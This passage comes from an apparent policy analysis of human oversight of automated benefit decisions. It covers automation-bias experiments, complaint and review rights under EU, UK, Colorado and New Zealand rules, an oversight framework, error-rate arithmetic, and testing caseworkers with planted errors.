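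**Confidence displays.** *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports the most promising result. Seventy-two doctors with training in AI diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Some doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and a confidence rating produced by three other language models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

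The interval is wide, so the real benefit could be very small or quite large. The doctors also received both kinds of display together, so the trial can't separate their effects. The researchers had inserted the errors themselves, which probably made the errors easier for the other models to detect. If several models miss the same error because they learned from similar data, the traffic light may be green when the recommendation is wrong. For the benefits office, the equivalent would be a second program that checks each recommended refusal independently. That could help, but much of the improvement would come from the second program.

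### How far the results carry over to a workplace

Caseworkers may do worse than the experiments suggest. The doctors in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, compared with two minutes at the benefits office. In the pathology experiment, time pressure did not make people change a right estimate to a wrong one more often, but when they made that change under pressure, their estimates seemed to be further off. There were too few cases for a firm conclusion about the size of these errors.

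Errors were also much more common in the experiments than in the benefits software. ChatGPT's recommendations were wrong in half of the cases for one group of doctors, and the mammography suggestions were wrong in 12 of the last 40. The benefits software wrongly recommends refusal about 100 times in 2,000. With only one bad recommendation in 20, caseworkers will probably find it harder to stay alert, and will have fewer chances to learn what a mistake looks like. They also rarely find out which refusals were wrong unless a claimant appeals.

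However, experiments often remove the sources of information that help reviewers most. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised trials of language models in medicine have used fixed written cases. A doctor in a consultation can ask the patient another question, and a caseworker can phone a claimant about a confusing payslip, but the hiring professionals could not question applicants. Reviewers at work may also know their local area, consult colleagues and recognise errors they have seen before.

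The office's full-file caseworkers, who have about 21 minutes and can contact claimants, would therefore likely do better than the participants in many of these experiments. The two-minute caseworkers would probably do worse. None of the experiments tested benefit claims, so the office would still need to measure what both groups catch.

Even good caseworkers will catch some mistakes more easily than others. If a claimant's letter explains that a payment was a one-off, they should be able to notice that the software counted it as regular income. They are much less likely to notice that the software recommends refusal slightly too often for one nationality, because they read one file at a time and each may look reasonable. Someone would have to compare hundreds of decisions to find that pattern.

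## Who should receive complaints about an automated decision?

Even the caseworkers who have 21 minutes for each file know only what the records contain and what the claimant has told them. The claimant may know that a large payment in March was back pay, or that the employer reported it in the wrong month. A caseworker could phone to ask, but probably wouldn't unless something in the file looked odd. The claimant can spot the mistake when they read the refusal letter, as long as it gives the actual reason.

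A complaint can bring in facts that neither the software nor the first reviewer had. This can give the office some of the advantage that Allegheny County's call workers had over their tool.

Complaints can also expose faults that nobody would notice in a single file. Suppose the benefits software counts holiday pay as regular income whenever an employer uses a certain payroll code. One caseworker sees such a claim in January and another sees one in March, and each takes it for an isolated mistake. If the same person receives fourteen complaints involving that employer, that person is likely to notice the pattern, and the office can search for all other refusals with the same code. Complaints are less useful for finding a slight bias against one nationality, because claimants see only their own refusals.

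### How specific the duties are

The New Zealand Government's *Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand* (2020), a set of commitments that government agencies sign, treats complaints as part of human oversight. Agencies promise to nominate a point of contact for public inquiries about algorithms and to provide a channel for challenging or appealing decisions that algorithms inform. These commitments are separate, so the official who answers questions may have no part in appeals. The charter sets no deadlines and does not specify what powers the contact or the appeal channel needs.

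Agencies also decide how far the charter binds them, because they rate each use of an algorithm by how likely it is to cause unintended harm and how serious the harm would be. They "must" apply the charter if the risk is high, "should" if it is moderate, and "could" if it is low. On a literal reading, a benefits office that rated its software as a moderate risk could sign the charter without nominating anyone.

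Under Article 27(1)(f) of the EU AI Act, the deployer only has to describe its complaint arrangements in the fundamental rights impact assessment, so an office could write that claimants may use its general complaints form. Article 86 is more definite. It gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This right covers decisions based on most stand-alone high-risk systems, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies even if a caseworker took part. But Article 86 does not give a claimant the right to have a wrong refusal corrected.

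It is also uncertain when people can start to use Article 86. Although the Digital Omnibus did not postpone the article itself, it postponed the rules that define high-risk systems, so a deployer could argue that it owes no explanations until December 2027.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, goes further for people whose posts or accounts a platform has removed. They have at least six months to complain, free of charge, and the platform must reverse its decision if the complaint shows the decision was wrong. The platform must decide complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff and not solely by automated means. The word "supervision" leaves room for a few qualified people to oversee software that sorts most of the complaints.

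In the UK, a new duty to handle data protection complaints began on 19 June 2026. Organisations must make it easy to complain, for example by providing a form that people can complete electronically or by other means. They must acknowledge a complaint within 30 days, then respond and report the outcome without undue delay. The duty covers breaches of data protection law. A claimant could use it to object that the office held the wrong income figures, but a complaint that the office had misread the benefit rules would usually have to go elsewhere. The UK's separate right to contest a decision applies only to solely automated decisions.

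California's rules similarly cover only decisions made without human involvement. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), they require a business either to let people opt out of these decisions or to offer an appeal to a human who can overturn them, with exceptions for some hiring and admissions decisions. A business whose staff properly review each case therefore does not have to offer an appeal. This is a weakness, because careful reviewers still miss mistakes, and the people affected by those mistakes need an appeal just as much.

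### Colorado's right to human review

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) avoids that problem. From 1 January 2027, people can ask for human review of an adverse decision that software "materially" influenced, even if a person made the final decision. The act covers public benefits as well as jobs, housing, credit, insurance, education and health care. But it defines a deployer as a person "doing business in Colorado", which may leave out government offices.

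The deployer must designate a trained reviewer with authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must consider any relevant primary evidence available and must not "default to the system output". A caseworker at the benefits office would therefore have to look at the payslip, not just reread the score and confirm it.

The deployer must offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the act does not define. The act also sets no deadline for finishing a review. People cannot sue under the act, so they depend on the state's attorney general to enforce it.

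The attorney general has to adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027. The August draft presumed that review was required for severe and irreversible denials of basic human needs, according to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*. Refusing an income-tested payment might well qualify. The state issued a revised draft on 6 October. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, argued for the US Chamber of Commerce that the duties should start no sooner than twelve months after the final rules are published, or at least be phased in. The state had kept the January date but said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations".

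A court could still delay the act. When the governor signed it in May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) noted that a pending legal challenge by the AI company xAI might postpone the start date. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan still gave that date as 1 January.

### The contact person in the Platform Work Directive

The most exact model comes from labour law. *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, covers companies that use software to organise people's work, such as ride-hailing and food delivery firms. The software may assign jobs, set pay and suspend accounts. According to the directive's preamble, workers often don't know the reasons for such decisions and cannot discuss them with a human contact.

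Article 10 requires a platform to have enough people overseeing its software, with the competence, training and authority to do the work, including authority to override automated decisions. The platform may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise penalise them for doing it. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. At least every two years, the platform must evaluate how individual decisions affect workers and involve the workers' representatives in the evaluation.

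Article 11 then gives the worker a series of rights after a decision:

- An explanation, spoken or written, of any decision that an automated system took or supported.
- Access to a designated contact person, with whom the worker can discuss the facts, circumstances and reasons behind it.
- Written reasons for serious decisions, such as a suspension or a refusal to pay, no later than the day they take effect.
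- A review on request, with a precise and substantiated written reply within two weeks.
- Correction of a decision that infringed the worker's rights or, if correction is impossible, adequate compensation.

The platform must also take steps to prevent similar decisions in future, if necessary by changing the system or no longer using it. Article 22 of the directive protects workers from adverse treatment for complaining.

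Suppose a courier's account is due for suspension on Monday because the software has inferred from location data that the courier faked a delivery. The platform must give the courier written reasons by Monday, and the courier can explain to the contact person that the customer had moved the pin on the map. If the courier asks for a review that day, the platform has two weeks to reply, and "we have reviewed your account and our decision stands" would probably not count as a substantiated answer. If the evidence supports the courier, the platform must correct the decision and consider why the software drew the wrong inference.

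The wording has gaps, however. The contact person must have the authority "necessary to exercise that function", but the text describes that function as discussing and clarifying. Article 11 does not give contact persons the authority to override decisions, which Article 10 expressly gives to overseers. A platform could therefore appoint a contact person who can explain suspensions but not lift them. The protection from dismissal covers those who perform oversight and evaluation but does not expressly mention contact persons, so a contact person who often sides with couriers may be more exposed to dismissal than an overseer.

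The deadlines don't fit together well either. The platform has two weeks from receiving a request to reply, but must correct an unlawful decision within two weeks of adopting it. If the platform unlawfully suspends a courier on 1 March and the courier complains on 10 March, the correction is due by 15 March and the reply by 24 March. National laws will need to reconcile the two deadlines.

Article 11 also excludes workers who count as "business users" under an earlier EU regulation on online platforms, which could leave out some self-employed people.

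A directive generally takes effect through national law, and most governments are late. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026), a Hungarian report based on research by EUobserver. About ten other states had finished consultations or published work plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had implemented parts of the directive. The day before the deadline, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reported that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft.

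*EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively". The Commission can take states that miss the deadline to the EU Court of Justice, which can fine them. Trade unions also worry about what the new laws will contain, and *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026) reports their warning that some countries plan to weaken existing labour laws. There is still almost no experience of how the directive's contact person works in practice.

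The table compares what each law or charter says about the person who receives the complaint.

| | Whom can people reach? | Deadline for a reply | Can the complaint change the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **New Zealand's charter** | A point of contact for inquiries, and a channel for challenges | None | Not specified |
| **AI Act, Articles 27(1)(f) and 86** | Not specified; the deployer owes an explanation | None | Not specified |
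| **Digital Services Act** | A complaint system that qualified staff supervise | No fixed number of days | Yes, the platform must reverse wrong decisions |
| **UK complaints duty** | The organisation | 30 days to acknowledge; no fixed date for the outcome | Not specified |
| **Colorado's act** | A designated, trained reviewer | None in the act itself | Yes, the reviewer can override the decision |
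| **Platform Work Directive** | A designated contact person | Two weeks | Yes, but the contact person may not have that power |

### Setting up the role

None of these laws fully specifies how the benefits office should handle complaints. The office could combine Colorado's reviewer, who must look at primary evidence and can override the decision, with the two-week deadline for replies in the European Union's directive, but it would still have several practical choices to make.

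The office could assign complaints to a small team and give each one to a single member, whose direct number goes in the first reply. A single named official would be easy to find but unavailable when on leave. A shared mailbox is always open, but claimants may have to repeat their story to whoever answers. The size of the team depends on how many people complain. If the office sends 1,970 refusals a year, a tenth of those claimants complain, and each complaint takes two hours, the team needs 394 hours a year, or about 56 seven-hour working days. This can't be an extra task for someone who already clears 200 files a shift.

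**Power to pause a decision.** Article 11 does not require a platform to restore a worker's account during a review, so a wrongly suspended driver may lose two weeks' income and have to hope for compensation later. For people who already receive a benefit, the contact person could pause a cut if the complaint identifies a specific mistake. Some claimants would complain only to delay a cut, and the office would have to recover some overpayments, but it can usually reclaim money more easily than a family can undo an eviction. New claimants have no payment to keep, so they would need a different remedy, such as a small advance or a faster review.

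A pause works only if people hear about the decision in time. The August draft of Colorado's rules (Colorado Department of Law, 2026) would have required notices to give the date an adverse decision takes effect, and gave a cut to an energy subsidy as one example.

**Independence from the first reviewer.** A caseworker who approved a refusal has a reason to defend it. According to the law firm Seyfarth, Colorado's August draft required the reviewer to be independent where feasible. In a small office, the only available reviewer may work beside the person whose decision is in question. An independent reviewer also adds little if they see only what the first reviewer saw. The office should therefore give the contact person the original documents and anything new the claimant sends.

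A two-week limit on replies stops complaints from going unanswered, but it can also encourage staff to confirm refusals quickly. So the office would need to count a reply as on time only if it addresses the claimant's objection. It would also have to give claimants long enough to complain. Someone who is ill, or who has to ask an employer for a corrected payslip, may easily miss a ten-day limit. The six months in the Digital Services Act would be enough for nearly everyone.

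An online complaint form costs the office little, but people who have no internet connection or can't read the language can't use it. The August draft in Colorado would have required a 24-hour online route for people who want more information about the system, but made other routes optional. For a benefits office, a phone line and a counter seem at least as important. Claimants should also be able to have a relative or an adviser complain for them, much as the Platform Work Directive lets representatives request a review on a worker's behalf, subject to national law. The office must also check that its letters arrive, because people can't complain about a decision they don't know about.

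The refusal letter largely determines whether a complaint is useful. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment on Colorado's rules by the master's student Kerry Thornhill, argues that people need to identify the grounds of a decision and investigate what may be wrong with it. A claimant told only "Your income is inconsistent with our records" will struggle to find the error, but one told "We counted the €1,400 your employer paid on 28 March as regular monthly pay" can reply that it was back pay and attach the letter that proves it.

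The Colorado Department of Law's August draft was similar. A deployer could not explain a decision just by citing its "internal standards or policies". It had to disclose any score that was a main reason for the decision, and if information was missing, it had to tell the person what to supply. An organisation that could not explain how the software influenced the decision would have broken the rule.

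Some refused claimants will be angry, and a few may threaten the person they reach. Claimants need to be able to reach the same person again, but a direct line and a first name or staff number would be enough, without a full name. Meetings should be held in a safe room. Contact persons also need protection from their own managers, because reopening refusals creates work for colleagues and makes the software look less accurate. If the office copies the directive, it should expressly extend the ban on dismissal and discipline to contact persons.

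### From a complaint to a repair

A contact person who corrects one refusal helps only that claimant. If the same payroll code affected 60 people, the other 59 still have not received their money. The European Union's directive is unusual in requiring platforms to address both the individual refusal and the error that affects other claimants.

For this to work, the contact person has to record more than the result. A useful entry would contain the software's reason for the recommendation, the software version, the document that showed the mistake, and whether the caseworker had opened that document. These details help distinguish a software fault from a rushed review or evidence that arrived late. The Colorado General Assembly's act may make faults easier to trace, because it requires deployers to keep compliance records for at least three years, and these may include version identifiers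 and change logs.

Someone also has to act on the entries. The benefits office could make it a rule to search past refusals after three confirmed mistakes with the same cause, and require the manager responsible for the software to respond in writing within a month. Three is an arbitrary threshold, and a rare but serious fault might justify a search after one complaint. If only the provider can fix the fault, the office will need a contractual right to a response. In the meantime, it can stop using the software for the affected claims.

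Affected people can find patterns themselves if they can compare cases. The Platform Work Directive requires platforms to let workers contact each other without the company reading their messages. Fifty couriers who discover that the software suspended all of them after the same map update have a much stronger case than one courier who suspects the update was responsible. Benefit claimants rarely have such a channel, but welfare advisers and charities may see enough cases to notice a pattern.

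### Who complains, and what appeal figures mean

All of this leaves the first step to the person harmed by the decision. That person may have just lost an income, may be ill, and may assume that the computer is right. People who depend on an organisation may also be afraid to annoy it. Simet and Bacciarelli describe Human Rights Watch research in a dozen countries in which drivers said they accepted unsafe rides because refusing might lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk. The same fear may make drivers reluctant to complain about the software, even where the law forbids retaliation.

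The few available figures suggest that most people never appeal. Cigna estimated that 5% of people would contest the kind of denial it issued in bulk. The patients suing UnitedHealth allege that only about 0.2% of its members appeal denied claims. They also allege that its software is wrong 90% of the time, a figure they base on how often denials are reversed on appeal.

The error rate can't be inferred from reversals, because people with strong evidence of a mistake are more likely to appeal. Suppose the benefits office refuses 1,970 claims in a year, 70 of them wrongly. Twenty of the 70 wrongly refused claimants appeal, as do five of the 1,900 who were correctly refused. If the contact person decides every appeal correctly, 20 of the 25 appeals succeed.

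The reversal rate is then 80%, although only 3.6% of the refusals were wrong. In general, if *e* is the share of refusals that are wrong, *p* the share of wrongly refused people who appeal, and *q* the share of correctly refused people who appeal, the reversal rate under perfect review is:

*e* × *p* / (*e* × *p* + (1 − *e*) × *q*)

Unless every refusal is wrong or none is, this equals *e* only if both groups are equally likely to appeal. In the example, *p* is about 29% and *q* about 0.3%, so the two rates are far apart.

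Real reviewers also miss errors. If the contact person usually defers to the software and reverses only two of the 25 refusals, the reversal rate falls to 8%, and the office may take this as evidence that its decisions are accurate. A reversal doesn't always mean the software made a mistake, because the claimant may have supplied a document that wasn't available for the original decision. A manager should therefore investigate a high reversal rate but can't infer the software's error rate from it, and a low rate doesn't show that the software is working well.

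The same caution applies to the Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas that Simet and Bacciarelli report. Nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those, or roughly 15 of every 100 workers surveyed, were later cleared of wrongdoing. These figures are self-reported, and the share who were cleared is not a success rate for appeals, since some workers may never have appealed. Workers who were not cleared could include people who broke the rules, people who gave up, and people who had done nothing wrong but whose appeals failed.

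If all 20 reversals on appeal corrected real mistakes, at least 20 refusals were wrong. To estimate how many others were wrong, the office has to check the cases of people who did not complain. It could draw 200 of the 1,945 uncontested refusals at random and have someone reread them against the original documents. If five were wrong, that would suggest about 49 mistakes among all 1,945, although with such a small sample the true number could be much lower or higher.

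The number of complaints can also mislead. If the contact person can only forward complaints to the caseworker who approved the refusal, claimants may soon learn that complaining makes no difference, and fewer will call. The office might then report the drop in complaints as an improvement.

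## What should an assessment require, and how can it be tested?

The benefits office can't work out from complaints how many wrong decisions get past its caseworkers. It has to measure this itself, but first it has to specify what the caseworkers need and how well they should perform. Two documents help with the specification. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, by Gaube and colleagues, sets out a framework that grew out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. The 2025 EDPS paper lists mistaken assumptions organisations make about the people who oversee automated decisions.

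### The Dagstuhl framework

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which designated people monitor a system and intervene to reduce its risks. They judge its effectiveness by how far it makes harm less likely or less severe, so an office can't establish that its oversight works just by describing who does it. They distinguish at least three layers:

- **Real-time oversight** covers single outputs. A caseworker checks one recommended refusal and can change it before the letter goes out.
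- **Systemic oversight** covers the system's behaviour over time. An analyst compares several months of refusals and has the software corrected, or changes the way caseworkers use it.
- **Compliance oversight** covers legal and contractual duties. A compliance officer checks, for example, whether refused claimants received the explanations the law requires.

People in every layer monitor, assess the risk, decide and then intervene. They can also pass a problem to another layer. For example, a caseworker who notices a recurring mistake can alert the analyst.

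The framework includes a template for writing all this down. The office first describes the task, the software and its known failures, the people who use it, and the rules they work under. For each layer, it describes the purpose of the oversight, the tools, the overseers' skills and authority, and constraints such as staff shortages. Finally, it records which signals the overseers watch, how often, how they decide, and what they can do.

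The researchers filled in the template for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, software transcribes recorded interviews and scores each applicant. Poor audio makes the transcripts less accurate, especially for applicants whose first language isn't English. The hiring manager therefore gets a warning about transcription errors for individual applicants, a technician watches for differences between groups, and a compliance officer judges whether a reported difference is unfair. Writing down the roles also showed that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other.

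The researchers completed these illustrative cases themselves. The cases show that the template can expose gaps in a plan, but not that organisations using it catch more errors. In the hiring example, the researchers acknowledge that managers may miss problems because they have many applicants and little time, but they don't say how many applicants or how much time. The benefits office could also fill in every field without giving these figures.

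Gaube and colleagues also describe three increasingly demanding levels of effectiveness. *Handover* means that a person takes over when the software fails or reaches the limits of its competence. *Error detection* means identifying bad outputs and deciding whether to override them. *Synergy* means overriding bad outputs and leaving good ones alone well enough that the person and the software together outperform either alone. The assessment should state which level the office is aiming for. An office aiming only at error detection can report every corrected mistake as a success, while one aiming at synergy also has to count the mistakes its caseworkers introduce.

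### Assumptions to check

Two of the twelve mistaken assumptions the EDPS lists concern the technology. One is that a system will hand over unusual cases to a person. The EDPS's example is Babylon Health's symptom checker, which a UK regulator criticised in 2018 for missing serious conditions such as heart attacks. An assessor should see software refer some difficult claims to a caseworker before accepting that it does so.

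Other assumptions are about how people and software work together, such as the belief that anyone with an override button can use it. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three categories of support. Advisers could override the category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

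The remaining assumptions are that overseers know what to do, are able to do it, and have intentions that suit the role. From 2016 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme sent debt notices to welfare recipients when their declared income didn't match tax records. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices, but many processed them without proper review, partly because their targets rewarded volume over accuracy.

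The EDPS chose these cases as illustrations, and knows some of them mainly through press reports. The cases show that each assumption can fail, but not how often. Still, they support the EDPS's proposal that an organisation whose staff rely heavily on recommendations should presume that the system is making the decisions. Under that presumption, the benefits office has to produce evidence that its caseworkers really decide, and the assessor doesn't have to prove otherwise.

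### Ten items to require

The table turns these points into ten items for the benefits office. Another organisation would need different evidence for some of them.

| Item | Question | Evidence | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Authority** | Can caseworkers reject a recommendation without permission? | Written powers, records of real overrides, interviews without managers present | They need approval, or managers discourage overrides |
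| **Information** | Do they see what they would need in order to disagree? | Copies of their screens, logs of the documents they open | Payslips or letters are missing or hard to reach |
| **Time per case** | Do they have as long as a competent review takes? | A timed trial of full reviews, monthly caseload and staff hours | The time available is shorter than the trial's typical review |
| **Training** | Can they recognise the software's known failures? | Results on past wrong recommendations | The office has only certificates of attendance |
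| **Incentives** | Does it cost them anything to disagree? | Targets, appraisals, and the steps needed to accept and to reject | Targets reward speed or agreement, or rejecting takes more work |
| **Timing** | Do they review a claim before the decision takes effect? | Time stamps for the review, the letter and the payment | Some refusals go out first |
| **Accuracy** | Are there fewer errors with review than without it? | Planted errors, and a second reading of overrides | Review adds errors, or nobody has measured it |
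| **Contact person** | Can refused claimants reach someone who can change the outcome? | Test calls, records of replies and corrections | Calls go unanswered, or the person can only forward complaints |
| **Stopping rule** | What result would make the office stop using the software, and who decides? | A written threshold, a named official, a practice run | There is no threshold, or no way to process claims without the software |
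| **Retesting** | When will the office test again? | Fixed dates, events that trigger a new test, past results | An update goes live without a test |

The benefits office should set its pass marks before it sees any results. In their paper on testing for compliance, Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, an organisation can justify almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible one. They also suggest combining checklists with experiments, because experiments need specialist skills and money that small organisations may lack. The office could assess most of the items in the table from records and interviews, and spend its testing budget on accuracy.

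The EDPS recommends training people with cases in which the system was wrong, and cites research in which exposure to failures reduced automation bias. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also calls for training with such cases, and adds that overriding the system should not harm the careers of people whose managers measure how many cases they process.

Time per case is harder to set because it depends on how much of the work a reviewer repeats. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes a long-standing concern in automation research that people either trust the machine too much or end up doing everything themselves. A regulator can still limit how long reviewers work at a time. According to the thesis *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, EU rules let airport staff screen X-ray images of baggage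 for only 20 minutes at a time, but little is known about how performance changes over that period. The limit therefore looks like a precaution, and the 20-minute figure wouldn't apply to benefit files.

Until the office has tested its caseworkers, it should present their accuracy as an assumption. *READY or Not* (2026), which proposes a method for evaluating AI agents in companies, treats the success rate of human review as something to measure or openly state as an assumption. The assumed rate can change the conclusion. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates payment errors in US food assistance and normally assumes that staff correct 80% of the errors AI flags. When that rate was varied, the number of jurisdictions that met the error target through AI-flagged review alone ranged from 17 to 21.

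### When does review reduce errors?

Suppose the benefits office expands and uses its software for every claim in the region. The software makes 10,000 recommendations a month, and 500 of them are wrong. The caseworkers correct 30% of the wrong ones, or 150. They also change 2% of the 9,500 correct ones, which adds 190 mistakes.

Errors therefore rise from 500 to 540 (350 that the caseworkers missed and 190 that they introduced). The caseworkers changed 340 recommendations, an override rate of 3.4%, which could look healthy to a manager who knows that the software is wrong 5% of the time. The office had some success at error detection, since its caseworkers corrected 150 mistakes, but it failed at synergy.

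Let *e* be the software's error rate, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false override rate, which is the share of correct recommendations that reviewers wrongly change. For each recommendation, review removes *e* × *c* errors on average and adds (1 − *e*) × *f*. It reduces errors only if:

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

Dividing both sides by *e* gives the catch rate the office needs:

*c* > *f* × (1 − *e*) / *e* = 0.02 × 0.95 / 0.05 = 0.38

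The caseworkers would have to catch more than 38% of the errors to leave claimants no worse off. The threshold is this high because there are 19 correct recommendations for every wrong one, so each percentage point of the false override rate cancels out 19 points of the catch rate.

Put more simply, review reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. Here, 150 of the 340 overrides (44%) are right. The office can check this share by having someone reread the overrides against the original documents, and it doesn't need to know the catch rate. At 21 minutes each, that would take about 119 hours a month.

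**Unequal harms.** The rule treats all mistakes as equally bad, but wrongly refusing a family's rent money usually does more harm than paying someone who isn't entitled. If an uncaught software error does *w* times as much harm as a wrong override, the office needs a catch rate above 0.38 / *w*. Suppose the software's errors are all wrong refusals, the caseworkers' errors are all wrong payments, and a wrong refusal is five times as bad. The threshold falls to 7.6%, so review with a 30% catch rate is well worth having. If the two kinds of error are reversed, the threshold rises to 190%, which is impossible to reach.

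In practice, both the software and the caseworkers will wrongly refuse some claims and wrongly pay others, so the office has to count these mistakes separately. Suppose the software recommends 2,000 refusals, 100 of them wrong, and 8,000 payments, 400 of them wrong. The caseworkers, who worry about fraud, correct 140 wrong payments but only 10 wrong refusals. They also turn 150 correct payments into refusals and 40 correct refusals into payments.

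| | Software alone | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 100 | 240 |
| Wrong payments | 400 | 300 |
| All errors | 500 | 540 |

The total has risen by only 8%, but wrong refusals have more than doubled. If each wrong refusal counts as five wrong payments, total harm rises from 900 to 1,500. The factor of five is a value judgment, so someone accountable for the policy should choose it and write it down before the test.

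**Time.** Three caseworkers who each work 140 hours a month have 25,200 minutes between them. That gives them about 2.5 minutes for each of 10,000 recommendations, even if they never take a break or phone a claimant. The office could hire more caseworkers or send fewer cases for review. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) models the second option, in which the software decides the cases it is most confident about and passes the doubtful ones to people. In the paper's simulations, extra review beyond a certain point added very little.

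Suppose the office sends its caseworkers the 2,000 most doubtful claims, which contain 350 of the 500 errors. They now have 12.6 minutes per claim, five times as long as before. Even if their catch rate and false override rate stay the same, they correct 105 errors and introduce 33, so the total number of errors falls to 428. With the extra time, they may well do better.

This depends on the software being less confident when it is wrong. In the example, 150 errors are among the 8,000 claims that nobody reads, and any refusals among those claims would legally be solely automated decisions. The office could avoid solely automated refusals by sending every recommended refusal to a caseworker along with the doubtful payments, but caseworkers would then have less time for each claim.

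### Testing with planted errors

To estimate the catch rate, the office needs a set of recommendations that it knows are wrong. Planting errors takes less work than finding them by rereading random files. A random sample of 400 files would contain only about 20 wrong recommendations, and if caseworkers had caught six of those, the 95% interval for the catch rate would run from about 15% to 52%. (Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in about 95 of every 100 repeated tests.)

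Airports already test their screeners with a system called Threat Image Projection. The EDPS describes how it adds fictional weapons to X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable times and immediately tells screeners whether they spotted them. The ICO's *Human review*, a guide for technical and compliance staff, lists a similar option called mystery shopping, in which organisations deliberately give reviewers misleading information.

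At the benefits office, a test could work as follows:

1. An assessor copies old claims whose correct outcome is well established, and replaces names and other identifying details.
2. The assessor attaches a wrong recommendation to some copies and a correct one to others.
3. The copies enter the normal queue, a few each day, and look like any other claim.
4. A marker that caseworkers can't see blocks all letters and payments for the copies, and somebody checks every evening that the block worked.
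5. After recording the decision, the assessor shows the caseworker what the correct answer was.

The office should put the false recommendations in copies of claims, not in live ones, because a caseworker who missed one in a live claim would wrongly refuse a real person. It should also tell caseworkers about the test, but not which files are part of it, and leave the planted files out of their productivity figures.

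The test needs a fairly large number of planted errors. If caseworkers catch 30 of 100, the 95% interval for the catch rate is about 22% to 40%. That includes the 38% threshold, so the office can't rule out that review is helping. If they catch 120 of 400, the interval is about 26% to 35%, so the office can be fairly confident that the catch rate is below 38%.

The threshold is also an estimate. If the actual rate of false overrides is 1.5% rather than 2%, the threshold falls to 28.5%, which is inside the narrower interval. The office would therefore have to measure both rates, and the second reading of overrides is probably the best way to identify false ones.

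Planting 400 errors in one month would nearly double the number of wrong recommendations that caseworkers see, and could make them more alert than usual. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's routine screening work. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a single session. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in routine work than in the session, where half the images showed cancer. An announced exam full of wrong recommendations would probably also overstate how many errors caseworkers normally catch. If the office plants 100 errors a month, the share of wrong recommendations rises only from 5% to about 5.9%, but it must wait four months for a result.

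Planted errors can mislead in other ways. If the assessor plants only obvious mistakes, such as a payslip in another person's name, the catch rate will look excellent, and a manager who wants a good result has a reason to choose them. Caseworkers may also learn to recognise the copies or warn each other about them. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends using a large library of test images that represents the items screeners are supposed to find, and pooling results until there are enough to analyse. With 400 planted files, each of the three caseworkers would see about 133, so a 30% catch rate would have a margin of about eight percentage points either side, which is too wide to rank the caseworkers.

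Past errors that came to light on appeal are useful in the library because they are real, but they include only errors that somebody found. The assessor should also add mistakes of kinds that caseworkers rarely notice, and separately compare many decisions to look for biases that don't show up in any single file.

### Other measures, and how they can mislead

**Blind second review.** A second caseworker decides a random sample of claims without seeing the first decision or, ideally, the software's recommendation. The EDPS describes this as the parallel form of the "four-eyes principle". In the sequential form, the second person sees the first decision before confirming or challenging it, and may be influenced by it. Blind review uses real claims, so it can reveal kinds of error that nobody thought to plant. However, it takes a lot of staff time. Reviewing 200 claims at 21 minutes each takes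 70 hours.

Agreement between two caseworkers doesn't prove that either is right. If both see the recommendation and always approve it, they will agree on all 10,000 claims and miss all 500 errors. They will also both get a claim wrong in the same way if the file lacks the employer's letter needed to decide it. Managers can raise the agreement rate by sampling simple claims, and caseworkers can raise it by comparing notes. A random sample, an independent reader and an occasional call to the claimant would prevent many of these problems.

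Timing logs are inexpensive and cover every case. They are best at revealing approvals made too quickly for a review to have happened, such as when a caseworker approves a forty-page file after three seconds. They are also easy to game. A caseworker who expects a manager to check the log can leave a file open without reading it, and a log of opened documents isn't much harder to game.

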